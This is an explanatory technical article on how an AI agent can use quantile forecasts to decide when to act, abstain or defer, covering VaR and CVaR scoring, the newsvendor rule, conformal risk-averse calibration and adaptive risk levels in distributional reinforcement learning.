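# Setting an AI agent's caution from the spread of its forecasts: when to act, hold back or hand over

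## What are predictive quantiles, and how can they set an agent's caution?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as placing an order, steering a boat or changing a file. It usually has more options than acting or not acting. It can act cautiously, with a smaller order or a slower course. It can abstain, taking no action. Or it can defer, passing the decision to a person or a stronger system, which takes extra money or time. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) lists such options alongside ordinary actions. The agent can then value deferring by the result the person or stronger system achieves, and a "safe" action by a modest result that holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed.

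To choose, the agent needs to estimate what acting would bring. A single number, such as an expected gain of $50, doesn't show how far off it may be. Many current systems instead forecast a range of outcomes. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) describes two such models for tables of data: TabPFN outputs a histogram of probabilities, and TabICLv2 outputs a set of quantiles. Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the full distribution of its future reward, usually also as quantiles. The agent could use the width of such a range to decide how careful to be, but the width may not be a reliable guide.

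### Quantiles, spread and calibration

A predictive quantile is a value that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability, if the forecast is right. If the 5% quantile of a gain is −$300, the forecast probability of losing more than $300 is 5%. The 50% quantile is the median. The spread is the distance between a high and a low quantile, usually the 95% and the 5%, which should have 90% of outcomes between them.

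Forecasters commonly learn quantiles by minimising the pinball loss, an error score that charges one rate for outcomes above the forecast and another for outcomes below it. For a quantile level τ (0.05 for the 5% quantile), a forecast a and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − a) when y is at or above a, and (1 − τ) × (a − y) when y is below a.

Suppose an action has ten equally likely gains, in dollars: −200, −50, −50, 10, 20, 40, 60, 70, 90, 110. With τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 for each dollar by which an outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.8 for each dollar by which it falls short. A forecast of −50 has an average loss of 27. Forecasts of −60 and −40 each have an average loss of 28, and a forecast of 10, the mean of the ten gains, has an average loss of 33. Raising the forecast from −50 to −49 adds 0.8 to the total loss for each of the three outcomes now below it and subtracts 0.2 for each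 of the seven above, a net increase of 1. Lowering it to −51 also increases the total by 1, because nine outcomes add 0.2 each and one subtracts 0.8. The value −50 is the 20% quantile of the list because one outcome in ten lies below it and three in ten lie at or below it.

Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the general argument. Let F(a) be the probability that the outcome is at or below the forecast a. As a rises, the expected loss changes at the rate (1 − τ)F(a) − τ(1 − F(a)), which simplifies to F(a) − τ. The expected loss is therefore smallest where F(a) = τ, which makes a the τ-quantile. Koenker traces such lopsided losses back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. His 1978 paper with Bassett extended them to quantiles that depend on inputs, which an agent needs because its forecast has to change with its situation.

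A forecaster is calibrated when outcomes fall below its 5% quantile 5% of the time, below its 25% quantile 25% of the time, and so on. A low pinball loss does not guarantee calibration, because the loss also rewards narrow forecasts. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) found that with very flexible models, the loss on fresh data can keep falling while calibration gets worse, leaving the forecasts narrower than the true noise.

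Landsgesell and colleagues distinguish a forecast's width from its calibration. A rule based on width can be applied before the agent acts, because width depends only on the forecast. Calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, so it can't be judged from a single forecast.

Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast's spread useful for setting caution. Simeone gives the example of a forecaster that ignores everything it observes and returns the same overall distribution every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its spread never changes, so an agent that based its caution on that spread would be equally careful everywhere.

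Coverage, the share of cases in which the outcome falls inside the forecast range, has a similar weakness. Suppose a 5–95% range catches 95% of outcomes in ordinary cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and 70% in unusual ones. Marginal coverage, the figure over all cases, is then exactly the intended 90%. But conditional coverage, the figure within a given kind of case, is only 70% in the unusual cases, where caution probably matters most. Some methods adjust ranges using past errors, but their standard guarantee is for marginal coverage.

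### Turning a forecast into a score

To compare actions, an agent has to boil each distribution down to one number. Value-at-risk (VaR) at risk level α is the α-quantile of the outcome. In Simeone's formula it is the largest value v for which

Pr(outcome ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, write it in terms of quantiles, with Z(u) for the u-quantile:

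CVaR at level α = (1/α) × the integral of Z(u) from u = 0 to u = α.

A smaller α means more caution in both, and at α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average. (Work that scores losses often runs the scale the other way. In *Biased Mean Quadrangle and Applications* (2026) α is a confidence level, and 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here.)

For the ten gains above and α = 0.2, VaR is −50 and CVaR is the average of −200 and −50, or −125. If the worst outcome were −2,000 instead of −200, VaR would stay at −50 and CVaR would drop to −1,025, because VaR limits only how often outcomes are bad, while CVaR also accounts for how bad they are. The two scores can therefore lead to quite different behaviour at the same α. At α = 0.5, the VaR of the original list is positive, so acting beats an abstention worth 0, but the CVaR is −54, the average of the worst five gains, which favours abstaining.

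Neither score measures spread. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deviation measures from risk measures. A deviation measures how far an outcome is from being constant, so it is zero for any constant, good or bad. A risk measure also depends on where the outcome lies. With losses turned into gains, the paper's formula linking the two becomes score = average − deviation, which in the example gives −125 = 10 − 135. A certain loss of $50 has a CVaR of −50 but a deviation of zero, so an agent that looked only at the deviation would miss the loss.

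Some agents do penalise spread directly. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mean–variance criterion, which subtracts a weighted variance from the average return, and notes that the same quantile estimates would also yield CVaR. Criteria of this family have a known defect. Grechuk and colleagues point out that the classical mean-based risk measure lacks monotonicity, the property that an action which never does worse than another never gets a worse score. CVaR has this property. For example, suppose a gamble pays $0 or $100 with equal probability. Its average and standard deviation are both $50, so an agent that subtracts twice the standard deviation scores it at −50 and prefers a certain $0, although the gamble can never pay less.

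### Two sources of width

A forecast can be wide because of chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the forecaster lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More data of the same kind does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a fair coin toss. An agent with outdated information about a supplier's price has epistemic uncertainty. More data would reduce it, and so would asking someone who knows the price. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a forecaster that knew the exact probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty, even with several outcomes still possible.

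The quantiles of the final forecast do not separate chance from missing knowledge. Suppose a forecaster holds two equally plausible models of a coin. If both models give heads a probability of one half, the combined forecast is 50–50 and all of the uncertainty is chance. If one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the combined forecast is still 50–50, but a better-informed person could predict the result. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard decomposition, which adds the average uncertainty within each model to the disagreement between models. The paper explains that this decomposition fits language models badly. A deployed model is a single set of weights, so there is no second model to disagree with it, and the formula counts all of its uncertainty as chance, including any that comes from missing knowledge.

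The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. In Lin and colleagues' scheme, an ambiguous request is aleatoric and calls for asking the user what they meant, while a missing fact calls for looking it up or deferring. The boundary between the two kinds depends on how the situation is analysed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even uncertainty about a coin toss can be treated as a lack of knowledge, because someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result. For an agent deciding whether to hand over, the practical question is whether the person it would ask knows something it does not.

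### Four forecasts

Suppose an agent is considering four unrelated actions and has a forecast of the net gain from each in dollars. Abstaining yields $0. Under one possible rule, the agent defers whenever the gap between the 5% and 95% quantiles exceeds $300. Under another, it acts only when the 5% quantile is above $0.

| Forecast | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | Spread (5–95%) | Defer if spread > 300 | Act if 5% quantile > 0 |
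|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 60 | agent keeps the decision | act |
| B | −300 | −40 | 50 | 140 | 400 | 700 | defer | do not act |
| C | −60 | −55 | −50 | −45 | −40 | 20 | agent keeps the decision | do not act |
| D | 100 | 250 | 400 | 550 | 700 | 600 | defer | act |

The spread rule stops D, which makes money throughout its forecast range, but allows C, which has the narrowest forecast of the four and loses money throughout. The low-quantile rule allows A and D and stops B and C. A and B have the same median but differ in how low their forecasts go, so the median alone is not enough either.

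Spread has other problems as a warning sign. The ranking of forecasts by spread can depend on which quantiles are used. B is wider than D between the 5% and 95% quantiles, but D is wider between the 25% and 75% quantiles, 300 against 180. An agent that scored each action by its median minus its spread would prefer C, a near-certain loss, to D, because C would score −70 and D −200. Spread also depends on the size of the action. If the agent could split B into four equal parts, each part would have a spread of 175, below the threshold of 300, though its 5% quantile would still be a loss of $75.

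The spread rule is the right one for a system whose only job is to predict a number and which may decline at a fixed cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) studies this task, where the best policy is to decline when the variance exceeds the cost, because the penalty is for prediction error and the variance is the expected error of the best guess. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the more general point that the proper measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and its losses, and that this measure is variance when the decision is a point prediction under squared error. An agent that earns or loses money by acting faces different losses. For D, the best choice is the same at every value from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so uncertainty about which value will occur does little harm.

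The low-quantile rule has a weakness too, because it ignores how bad outcomes are below the lowest quantile. If the worst 5% of outcomes under A were all losses of $10,000, the average gain would fall to about −$450, but the five numbers in the table would not change, so an agent following the rule would still act. CVaR at the 5% level would reveal the problem, but calculating it requires a forecast of the tail itself, which these five quantiles do not contain.

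### Three proposals

Researchers have put forecasts like these to three different uses, which are easy to run together.

Some systems still score actions by VaR or CVaR but lower the risk level α as the forecast widens. ART-IQN, a navigation method from Zhang and colleagues, estimates uncertainty from the lower tail of the predicted return and adjusts the CVaR level accordingly. A crude version for the table would score an action by its median when the spread is at most 100 and by its 5% quantile when the spread is wider. A then scores 50, B −300, C −50 and D 100, and the agent acts on A and D. D's wide spread makes the agent more careful but doesn't stop it from acting, because the score still depends on where the forecast lies.

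Other systems defer when the spread is large, which changes who decides but not the scoring. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent for simulated mazes that calls an expert when the variance of its predicted return reaches a threshold. They reason that help can matter most in high-variance states, where the agent alone might do very badly or very well. This is a fair argument for deferring D if the expert can steer the outcome from $100 towards $700, but not if the expert can only approve or refuse. *ReDAct* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents, in which a small model passes a step to a larger one when its uncertainty about its next action, rather than about a forecast in dollars, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set from a target number of calls to the larger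 model per episode, so it reflects a budget rather than how bad a mistake would be.

The last proposal keeps α fixed and bases the decision on a low quantile. Simeone's risk-averse agent picks the action with the highest VaR. Abstaining has a VaR of 0, so with a single action the agent acts when the α-quantile is positive. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (Liu, de Castro and Galvao, 2026) traces a parallel model in economics to Manski in 1988: a person chooses the option with the highest quantile at some level, and that level is their attitude to risk. The level then describes the decision-maker and doesn't change with the forecast. It still has to be set, and the setting can change the decision, since B fails at the 5% and 25% levels but passes at 50%.

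The crude spread-adjusted score and the fixed 5% quantile recommend the same actions on the four forecasts. They differ on a narrow forecast that dips slightly below zero, such as (−5, 10, 25, 40, 55). Its spread is only 60, so the spread-adjusted agent scores it by the median and acts. The agent with the fixed level scores it at −5 and abstains, giving up a likely gain of about $25 to avoid a small chance of a loss. Which choice is sensible depends on whether the risk level should vary with the forecast.

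## If the forecast is right, what should decide how cautious to be?

For many decisions, an agent's caution should depend on how harmful it is to err in each direction. This determines which quantile of the forecast the agent should act on. The spread already affects the value of that quantile, so an agent that also switches to a different quantile when the forecast widens counts the spread twice. The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing demand.

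### The newsvendor rule

Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs b and each unsold unit costs h. Adding one unit to an order of x saves b if demand turns out to be above x and wastes h if it doesn't. With F(x) for the forecast probability that demand is at or below x, the extra unit is worth ordering as long as

b × (1 − F(x)) > h × F(x).

The two sides are equal where F(x) = b / (b + h), so the best order is the quantile of demand at that level. The total cost of an order is the pinball loss at that level multiplied by b + h. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) calls this link to quantiles a fundamental observation. Because of the link, a seller can learn orders from past data by quantile regression.

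A shortage cost of $9 and a surplus cost of $1 put the level at 90%. For a normal demand forecast with a median of 100, the 90% quantile is about 113 if the standard deviation is 10 and about 151 if it is 40. The margin above the median grows fourfold, from 13 units to 51, while the level stays at 90%.

If the two costs are swapped, the level is 10% and the best orders are 87 and 49, so the best order is smaller when the forecast is wider. If the costs are equal, the best order is 100 whatever the spread. So the agent can't work out from the spread alone whether a larger or smaller order is more cautious.

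The same reasoning applies when an agent must decide whether to take an action that either works or fails. Suppose it earns $10 for promising delivery by Friday and keeping the promise, but loses $90 if the parcel is late. Promising is profitable on average when the chance of lateness is below 10%, which means the 90% quantile of the arrival time falls before the deadline. The $10 gain and $90 loss determine the 90% figure. A wider forecast moves that quantile later, so the agent makes fewer promises without being told to be more careful.

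### Counting the spread twice

Suppose the seller with the wide forecast (standard deviation 40) also adjusts the level because the forecast is wide.

| Level | Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 127 | $87 |
| 90% | 151 | $70 |
| 99% | 193 | $94 |

Raising the level to 99% adds about a third to the expected cost, and lowering it to 75% adds about a quarter. The order of 151 already includes all the extra stock that the wider forecast justifies.

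The right level can still differ from case to case if the costs do. In the simulations of *Contextual Decision Making* (2026), the shortage penalty ranges from 30 to 120 depending on service priorities and operating conditions. If the surplus cost were 30, the right level would range from 50% to 80%. If bad weather both widens the demand forecast and makes shortages costlier, the right level will rise with the spread. But it rises because of the cost, so an agent that had learned to follow the spread would choose the wrong level once the spread and the cost stopped moving together.

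The argument so far assumes that the agent knows how much harm an error would do, that this harm grows in proportion to the error, and that the forecast is right for the kind of case at hand. Often at least one of these assumptions fails. Four replies to the argument are based on such failures or on a different view of the goal.

### Losses that hurt more than in proportion

Losing $1 million at once may bankrupt a company, which is much worse than losing $1,000 a thousand times over several years. Average losses don't reflect this difference, so perhaps an agent should be extra cautious when its forecast is wide.

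One common way to express such aversion to large losses is to score orders by CVaR, and doing so doesn't make the level depend on the spread. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, use the known solution for a seller who maximises the CVaR of profit: order the quantile at level

α × b / (b + h).

At α = 0.2 the level in the example drops from 90% to 18%, and the orders become about 91 and 63. Caution here means ordering less, because profit is worst when demand is weak and stock goes unsold. The formula would not apply to a hospital that runs out of blood, where the harm comes from the shortage itself. Besbes and Rieger note that scoring the cost of the mismatch between stock and demand, instead of profit, can give a different order quantity. Even then, making a normal forecast four times as wide makes every shortage and surplus four times as large, so the best order stays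 at the same level, the same number of standard deviations from the median.

The reply does hold when a cost isn't proportional to the size of the error. Suppose a surplus still costs $1 a unit but a shortage of s units costs 0.95 × s² dollars. With a standard deviation of 10, the best level is 90%, as before. With a standard deviation of 40, it is about 97%, and the best order is 174 instead of 151. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for this, because minimising the expected cost over the whole forecast already gives the higher level. If the surplus cost grew with the square instead, the same calculation would lower the level as the forecast widened, so no formula based on the spread alone could be right for both sellers.

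To be cautious enough about irreversible mistakes, an agent mostly needs to count their full harm. If it deletes the only copy of a file, the harm includes everything the owner can no longer do with that file. Counting this harm raises how confident the agent must be before any such deletion, whether its forecast is narrow or wide.

### Unknown costs

A user who tells an agent to "be careful with stock" hasn't said what a shortage costs. If the agent can put probabilities on the possible costs, and the costs don't depend on demand, it can use their averages in the newsvendor rule. A shortage cost that is equally likely to be $4 or $14 leads to the same 90% level as a known cost of $9.

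If the cost of a shortage can't be estimated, someone has to choose the service level (the chance that stock covers demand) directly, and that choice implies how costly a shortage is relative to a surplus. A level of 90% implies that a missing unit is 9 times as costly as an unsold one, and 99% implies 99 times. An agent that moves from 90% to 99% when its forecast widens is therefore acting as if shortages had become eleven times as costly relative to surpluses. Costs do sometimes change that much, but a wider forecast is poor evidence that they have.

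The level can also be estimated from past choices. Liu and colleagues do this for US consumers, using a model in which people maximise a quantile of their future satisfaction. They need data on at least two kinds of asset, because data on one would not be enough to identify the level. Their estimate is about 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.49, which indicates slightly more caution than maximising the median. The model assumes one constant level, so the estimate cannot show whether people become more cautious when the future looks more uncertain.

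### Uncertain quantiles

An agent never knows the true distribution, so its 90% quantile is an estimate. It can account for this uncertainty by including it in the forecast and keeping the level at 90%, rather than raising the level to be more cautious. If the standard deviation in the example is equally likely to be 10 or 40, the 90% quantile of the combined forecast is about 134, and ordering that amount gives the lowest expected cost.

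Small samples need a correction that depends on how many demands the agent has seen, not on their spread. With ten past demands, the obvious estimate of the 90% quantile is the ninth smallest. But the next demand is equally likely to land in any of the eleven gaps around the ten past values, so the chance that it falls below the ninth smallest is only 9/11, or 82%. Using the largest past demand instead raises the chance to 10/11, or 91%.

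Besbes and Rieger study a subtler effect. They consider a seller who learns orders from past data again and again, for different products or seasons, and they apply CVaR to the whole process, so that an unlucky sample counts as a risk alongside unlucky demand. Ordering the sample quantile can then fail however much data the seller collects. In their example demand takes one of two values, and the learned order keeps jumping between the two extremes. Under expected cost, halving the worst-case gap to a seller who knows the distribution takes about four times as much data. Under CVaR it takes about sixteen times as much, even for the best possible method. Their simplest remedy is to average the past demands ranked just above and below the sample quantile. This steadies the order without moving its target level. (A forecast that is systematically wrong in the tail is a different problem, since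 it can make any level the wrong one.)

### A budget of failures

The last reply keeps the same costs and forecast but changes the goal. An operator may want to limit the overall failure rate, for example so that no more than 10% of an agent's decisions turn out worse than promised. The agent can then allow a higher failure rate in some cases than in others, as long as the overall rate stays within the limit.

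Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out the best way to share it. The agent sees some information X, such as a chest X-ray, but not the true state Y, such as the diagnosis. It chooses an action a(X) and a guaranteed utility ν(X), and its problem is to

maximise the average of ν(X), subject to Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where u is the utility of an action in a given state. For a single case this is the VaR rule. Over many cases, the constraint limits only the average failure rate.

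The solution uses prediction sets, which are lists of possible states that contain the true one with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building such sets from past errors. Given a set, the agent finds the worst result of each action over the states in the set and picks the action whose worst result is best. This is called a max-min choice. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other policy does better against the least favourable distribution if the agent knows only the sets and their overall coverage, and α is below 0.5.

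A set carries much less information than a full distribution, so one would expect the agent to lose something by relying on it. Simeone gives a short proof that it need not, for a single case:

- Take any set that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the max-min action yields at least its worst result over the set. The VaR of the action is therefore at least that worst result.
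- Now take the action with the highest VaR, call that value V, and form the set of all states in which this action yields at least V. By the definition of VaR, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The worst result of the action over the set is at least V, so a max-min choice from this set also guarantees at least V.

No action has a VaR above V, so the two methods give the same value. Kiyani and colleagues prove the same equivalence for the problem with an average failure rate. The set has to be the right one, however, because an arbitrary set with 90% coverage gives a guarantee that is valid but may be poor.

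### How the budget divides

Suppose half of an agent's cases are steady, gaining $50 nine times in ten and $40 otherwise. The other half are volatile, gaining $100 four times in five and losing $100 otherwise. The agent can also abstain and gain $0, and its failure budget is 10%.

If the agent allows a 10% failure rate in each kind of case, it can guarantee $50 in the steady cases but abstains in the volatile ones, where a loss is too likely. Its average guarantee is $25. If it instead allows no failures in the steady cases and 20% in the volatile ones, it can guarantee $40 and $100, an average of $70, with the same overall limit on failures.

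The general solution has the same form. Let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that some action reaches with probability t in case x. The agent gives each case the coverage t that maximises

θ(x, t) + β × t,

with one number β for all cases, chosen so that the average coverage is 1 − α. β works as a price: the agent gives up coverage in a case only where doing so raises the guarantee by more than β per unit. In the example, any β between 100 and 500 produces the second split. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends this solution, again with a single β, to counterfactual decisions, which involve the outcomes that different actions would have.

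So a fixed overall budget justifies varying the level from case to case. But in this example the agent takes more risk where the forecast is wider, the opposite of lowering α as the spread grows. The same happens with two equally common kinds of bell-shaped forecast, with standard deviations of 10 and 40, if the agent has one action and keeps coverage above 50% everywhere. The best division of a 10% budget allows failures in about 3% of the narrow cases and 17% of the wide ones, because each extra point of coverage reduces the guaranteed value more when the forecast is wide. However wide its forecast, a case may still get none of the budget if abstaining guarantees almost as much as acting, because allowing failures then gains little.

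An operator may dislike this division, especially if the volatile cases all belong to one customer. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory also allows a separate limit for each named group. A 10% limit in each group would bring the average guarantee in the example back to $25.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues turn the solution into an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC). RAC needs a model that estimates the probability of each state, and n past cases that the model did not train on and whose states are known.

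1. For each coverage level t, the agent uses the model to find the utility that each action reaches with probability t. It keeps the best action and its value, which is an estimate of θ(x, t).
2. For a trial value of β, it picks the coverage that maximises θ(x, t) + β × t. This fixes an action, a guaranteed utility and a set, which consists of all states in which the action yields at least that utility.
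3. When a new case arrives, the agent supposes in turn that each possible state is the true one. For each, it finds the lowest β at which the sets contain the true state in at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases.
4. It keeps the supposed state if the new case's set at that β contains it.
5. It makes a max-min choice over the states it has kept. The worst result of the chosen action is the guarantee.

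The guarantee then holds with probability at least 1 − α, provided the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This is true even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A poor model lowers the utility the agent can guarantee but doesn't make the guarantee fail more often.

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing). With AI assistance, they built a table that gave each combination of label and action a utility from 0 to 10. An agent that maximised expected utility with a calibrated model had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. RAC at α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations,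 RAC at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but lowered average utility by 15%. RAC also gave higher guarantees at every α than three other ways of building prediction sets.

The 60% figure partly reflects the utility table. For a healthy patient, no action scores 10 and testing scores 4. For a patient with COVID-19, no action scores 0 and testing scores 8. If the patient either is healthy or has COVID-19, no action has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of COVID-19 is below 43%. A doctor who finds that threshold unacceptable would assign different utilities, and correcting the table would make the ordinary expected-utility agent more careful too.

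### The level as taste

The argument so far derives the level from costs or a budget. In Manski's model of choice by quantiles, the level is instead a basic preference, usually written τ (the same quantity as α for VaR). Rostek gave these quantile preferences a foundation in axioms in 2010. As Liu and colleagues explain, the model separates what a person believes, given by the forecast, from how much risk they accept, given by τ.

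Forecasts A and B in the earlier table both have a median of $50, but B's low quantiles are lower and its high quantiles are higher. In Rostek's terms, B involves more downside risk. Someone who maximises the 25% quantile prefers A ($35 against −$40), and someone who maximises the 75% quantile prefers B ($140 against $65). Risk aversion is usually modelled with a utility function that flattens as wealth rises, but this would not change either choice, because any increasing function leaves the order of the quantiles unchanged.

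Someone with a fixed τ still becomes more careful when risk rises. In *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2025) show that in the simplest case an investor holds a risky asset only if its τ-quantile is higher than the safe return. Suppose τ is 0.4, the safe return is 2% and the risky asset's return is normal with a mean of 5%. The investor holds the asset when its standard deviation is 10%, because the quantile is about 2.5%, and sells if the standard deviation doubles to 20%, because the quantile falls to about −0.1%. They also relate the rule to Roy's safety-first principle of 1952. If the τ-quantile is at or above some floor, the chance of ending below that floor is at most τ. It may be easier to ask a user about that chance than about a quantile.

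An agent may serve several people who prefer different quantile levels. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) studies scores that average several quantiles with chosen weights. With equal weights on the 5% and 50% quantiles, B scores −125 and D scores 250. CVaR and the ordinary average are also weighted averages of quantiles.

Treating the level as taste can lead an agent to reverse its plans because, as Baruník and colleagues prove, quantile preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent at the 10% level can take a certain $10 or a gamble that pays $0 with probability 15% and $100 otherwise. The gamble's 10% quantile is $0, so the agent takes the $10. Now suppose a coin toss comes first: heads pays $200 with no further choice, and tails leads to the same choice as before. Before the toss, a plan to gamble has only a 7.5% chance of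 ending at $0, so its 10% quantile is $100 and the agent prefers it. If the coin lands tails, the agent drops that plan and takes the $10.

### What the quantile leaves out

The more serious objection, already raised for forecast A, is that losses below the quantile don't count, however large they are. In the example with steady and volatile cases, raising the possible loss from $100 to $10,000 would not change the guarantee. The agent would still accept a 20% chance of that loss in every volatile case, and its average result in those cases would be −$1,920.

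Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, make this case against the max-min choice. They assume that the agent knows only that the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and they ask for the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution that fits. The expected loss of an action is then

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

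where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. The max-min choice is the first term alone.

They repeated the X-ray experiment with a second table in which the losses for severe mistakes were ten times larger. If the set for a patient contains only "normal" and α is 0.1, the max-min agent chooses no action, which has a loss of 0 inside the set. Under the corrected rule, no action scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 and testing scores 6, so the agent orders a test. With the original table, no action would score only 1, and both rules would choose it. In the experiment, RAC and the corrected method had similar worst-case results with the original losses. With the tenfold losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while the corrected method stayed stable, almost eliminated the worst mistakes and came close to the average loss of an agent that simply minimised expected loss. The larger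 losses alone make that last agent more careful. If "normal" and COVID-19 were the only possibilities, it would choose no action only when the chance of COVID-19 was below 6%, compared with 43% under the original table.

An agent can also replace VaR with CVaR. In an example from Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, a base station aims a radio beam at a phone, but its estimate of the angle is off by 3 degrees to one side or the other. At α = 0.3, once one side has a probability of 70%, the VaR rule aims the beam entirely at that side because it ignores the other 30% of outcomes. The CVaR rule shifts the beam gradually and keeps some signal on the less likely side.

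In a more realistic simulation of streets in Munich, the target was an average loss of at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst 20% of outcomes. The VaR rule missed this target in 53.4% of 500 trials, and the CVaR rule missed it in none. The VaR rule was not designed to meet a CVaR target, so these misses don't violate its own guarantee. But an operator who wants to limit the size of rare losses could easily set a quantile level in the mistaken belief that it does so.

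## How do learning agents set their risk level from the spread, and does it beat a fixed level?

Some learning agents lower the risk level α when their forecasts widen, although there is little reason to do so if the forecasts are accurate. Designers use this approach because they rarely know in advance how cautious a robot should be in a new place, and a fixed level may be too cautious in open space and not cautious enough among obstacles. In tests so far, agents that adjust α this way have usually beaten a badly chosen fixed level, but they have not reliably beaten a well-chosen one. Nearly all of these tests are simulations, many of them of small drones and boats.

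### One network, many risk levels

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that most of these agents use. A standard value-learning agent estimates only the average return for each action. The return is the total of future rewards, with later ones discounted. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a quantile level τ as an extra input and outputs that quantile of the return for each action. Querying the network at many levels gives the whole distribution.

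The network learns from single steps. After an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state, the agent draws two random levels, τ and τ′, and computes

error = r + γ × Z(τ′) for the best next action − Z(τ) for the action just taken,

where Z is the network's output and γ is a discount slightly below 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce a smoothed pinball loss on this error at level τ.

To score an action by CVaR, the agent averages the quantiles of Z at levels drawn uniformly between 0 and α. Changing α changes only which quantiles are averaged, so the agent can use a different α at every step without retraining.

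Suppose a boat can go straight through a gap or turn away, and the network predicts eight equally likely returns for each choice. The returns are −30, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 65 and 70 for going straight, and 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45 and 50 for turning away.

| α | Score for straight | Score for turning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9 | 33.8 | straight |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 29.2 | straight |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 | turn |
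| 0.25 | −5.0 | 15.0 | turn |

A return depends on what the agent does later, so quantiles learned while picking next actions by their average return describe a future in which the agent keeps choosing that way. If it then acts at α = 0.25 on every step, its forecasts no longer match its behaviour. Applying CVaR afresh at each step can also make an agent abandon its own earlier plan. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) deals with the mismatch between forecasts and behaviour by training one agent to follow many risk levels.

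Dabney and colleagues also point out that the distribution captures randomness in the returns, not uncertainty about the network's own estimates. The width of an IQN forecast therefore mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, including the effect of anything the sensors don't detect. In a place unlike anything in its training, the network may well give a narrow but wrong forecast.

### Adjusting the level in use

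ART-IQN is the main method that sets α from the forecast while the agent is working. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, built it for a 27.5-gram drone whose four laser beams miss any obstacle that lies between them. During training the drone draws a new α for each flight. In use, it repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. It takes the action with the highest CVaR at the current α.
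2. It computes the tail variance of that action's return from N quantiles, Z₁ to Z_N: (2/N) × the sum of (Zᵢ − median)² over the lower half of them.
3. It subtracts the previous tail variance to get the change, f.
4. It lowers one weight, w₁, by 0.5 × f and raises another, w₂, by the same amount.
5. It sets α = 0.1 + 0.9 × exp(w₁) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂)), which keeps α between 0.1 and 1.

The tail variance covers only the lower half of the forecast, so a chance of an unusually good result doesn't make the drone more careful. In the boat example, with the fourth of the eight returns as the median, the tail variance is 1,850 for going straight and about 219 for turning.

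The update is simpler than Liu and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a kind of forecasting. The changes in step 4 add up to the current tail variance minus the starting one, so α depends only on how wide the lower half is now compared with the start of the flight. A drone that starts in a dangerous spot therefore treats that spot's spread as normal.

The rule is also sensitive to the size of the rewards. Suppose the weights start 4 apart, so that α is 0.98. A rise of 8 in the tail variance then lowers α to 0.12. That rise is small for a drone that earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 25 for a collision. It could mean that returns in the lower half typically lie 3 points from the median instead of at it. In practice, α may jump between high and low values rather than change gradually. Doubling all the rewards would quadruple the tail variance and make the jumps more abrupt.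 Liu and colleagues set the step size of 0.5 by hand and say that it would be worth optimising.

Like other measures of spread, the tail variance doesn't depend on how good or bad the forecast outcomes are overall, so the rule would make the agent bold even if a crash were certain.

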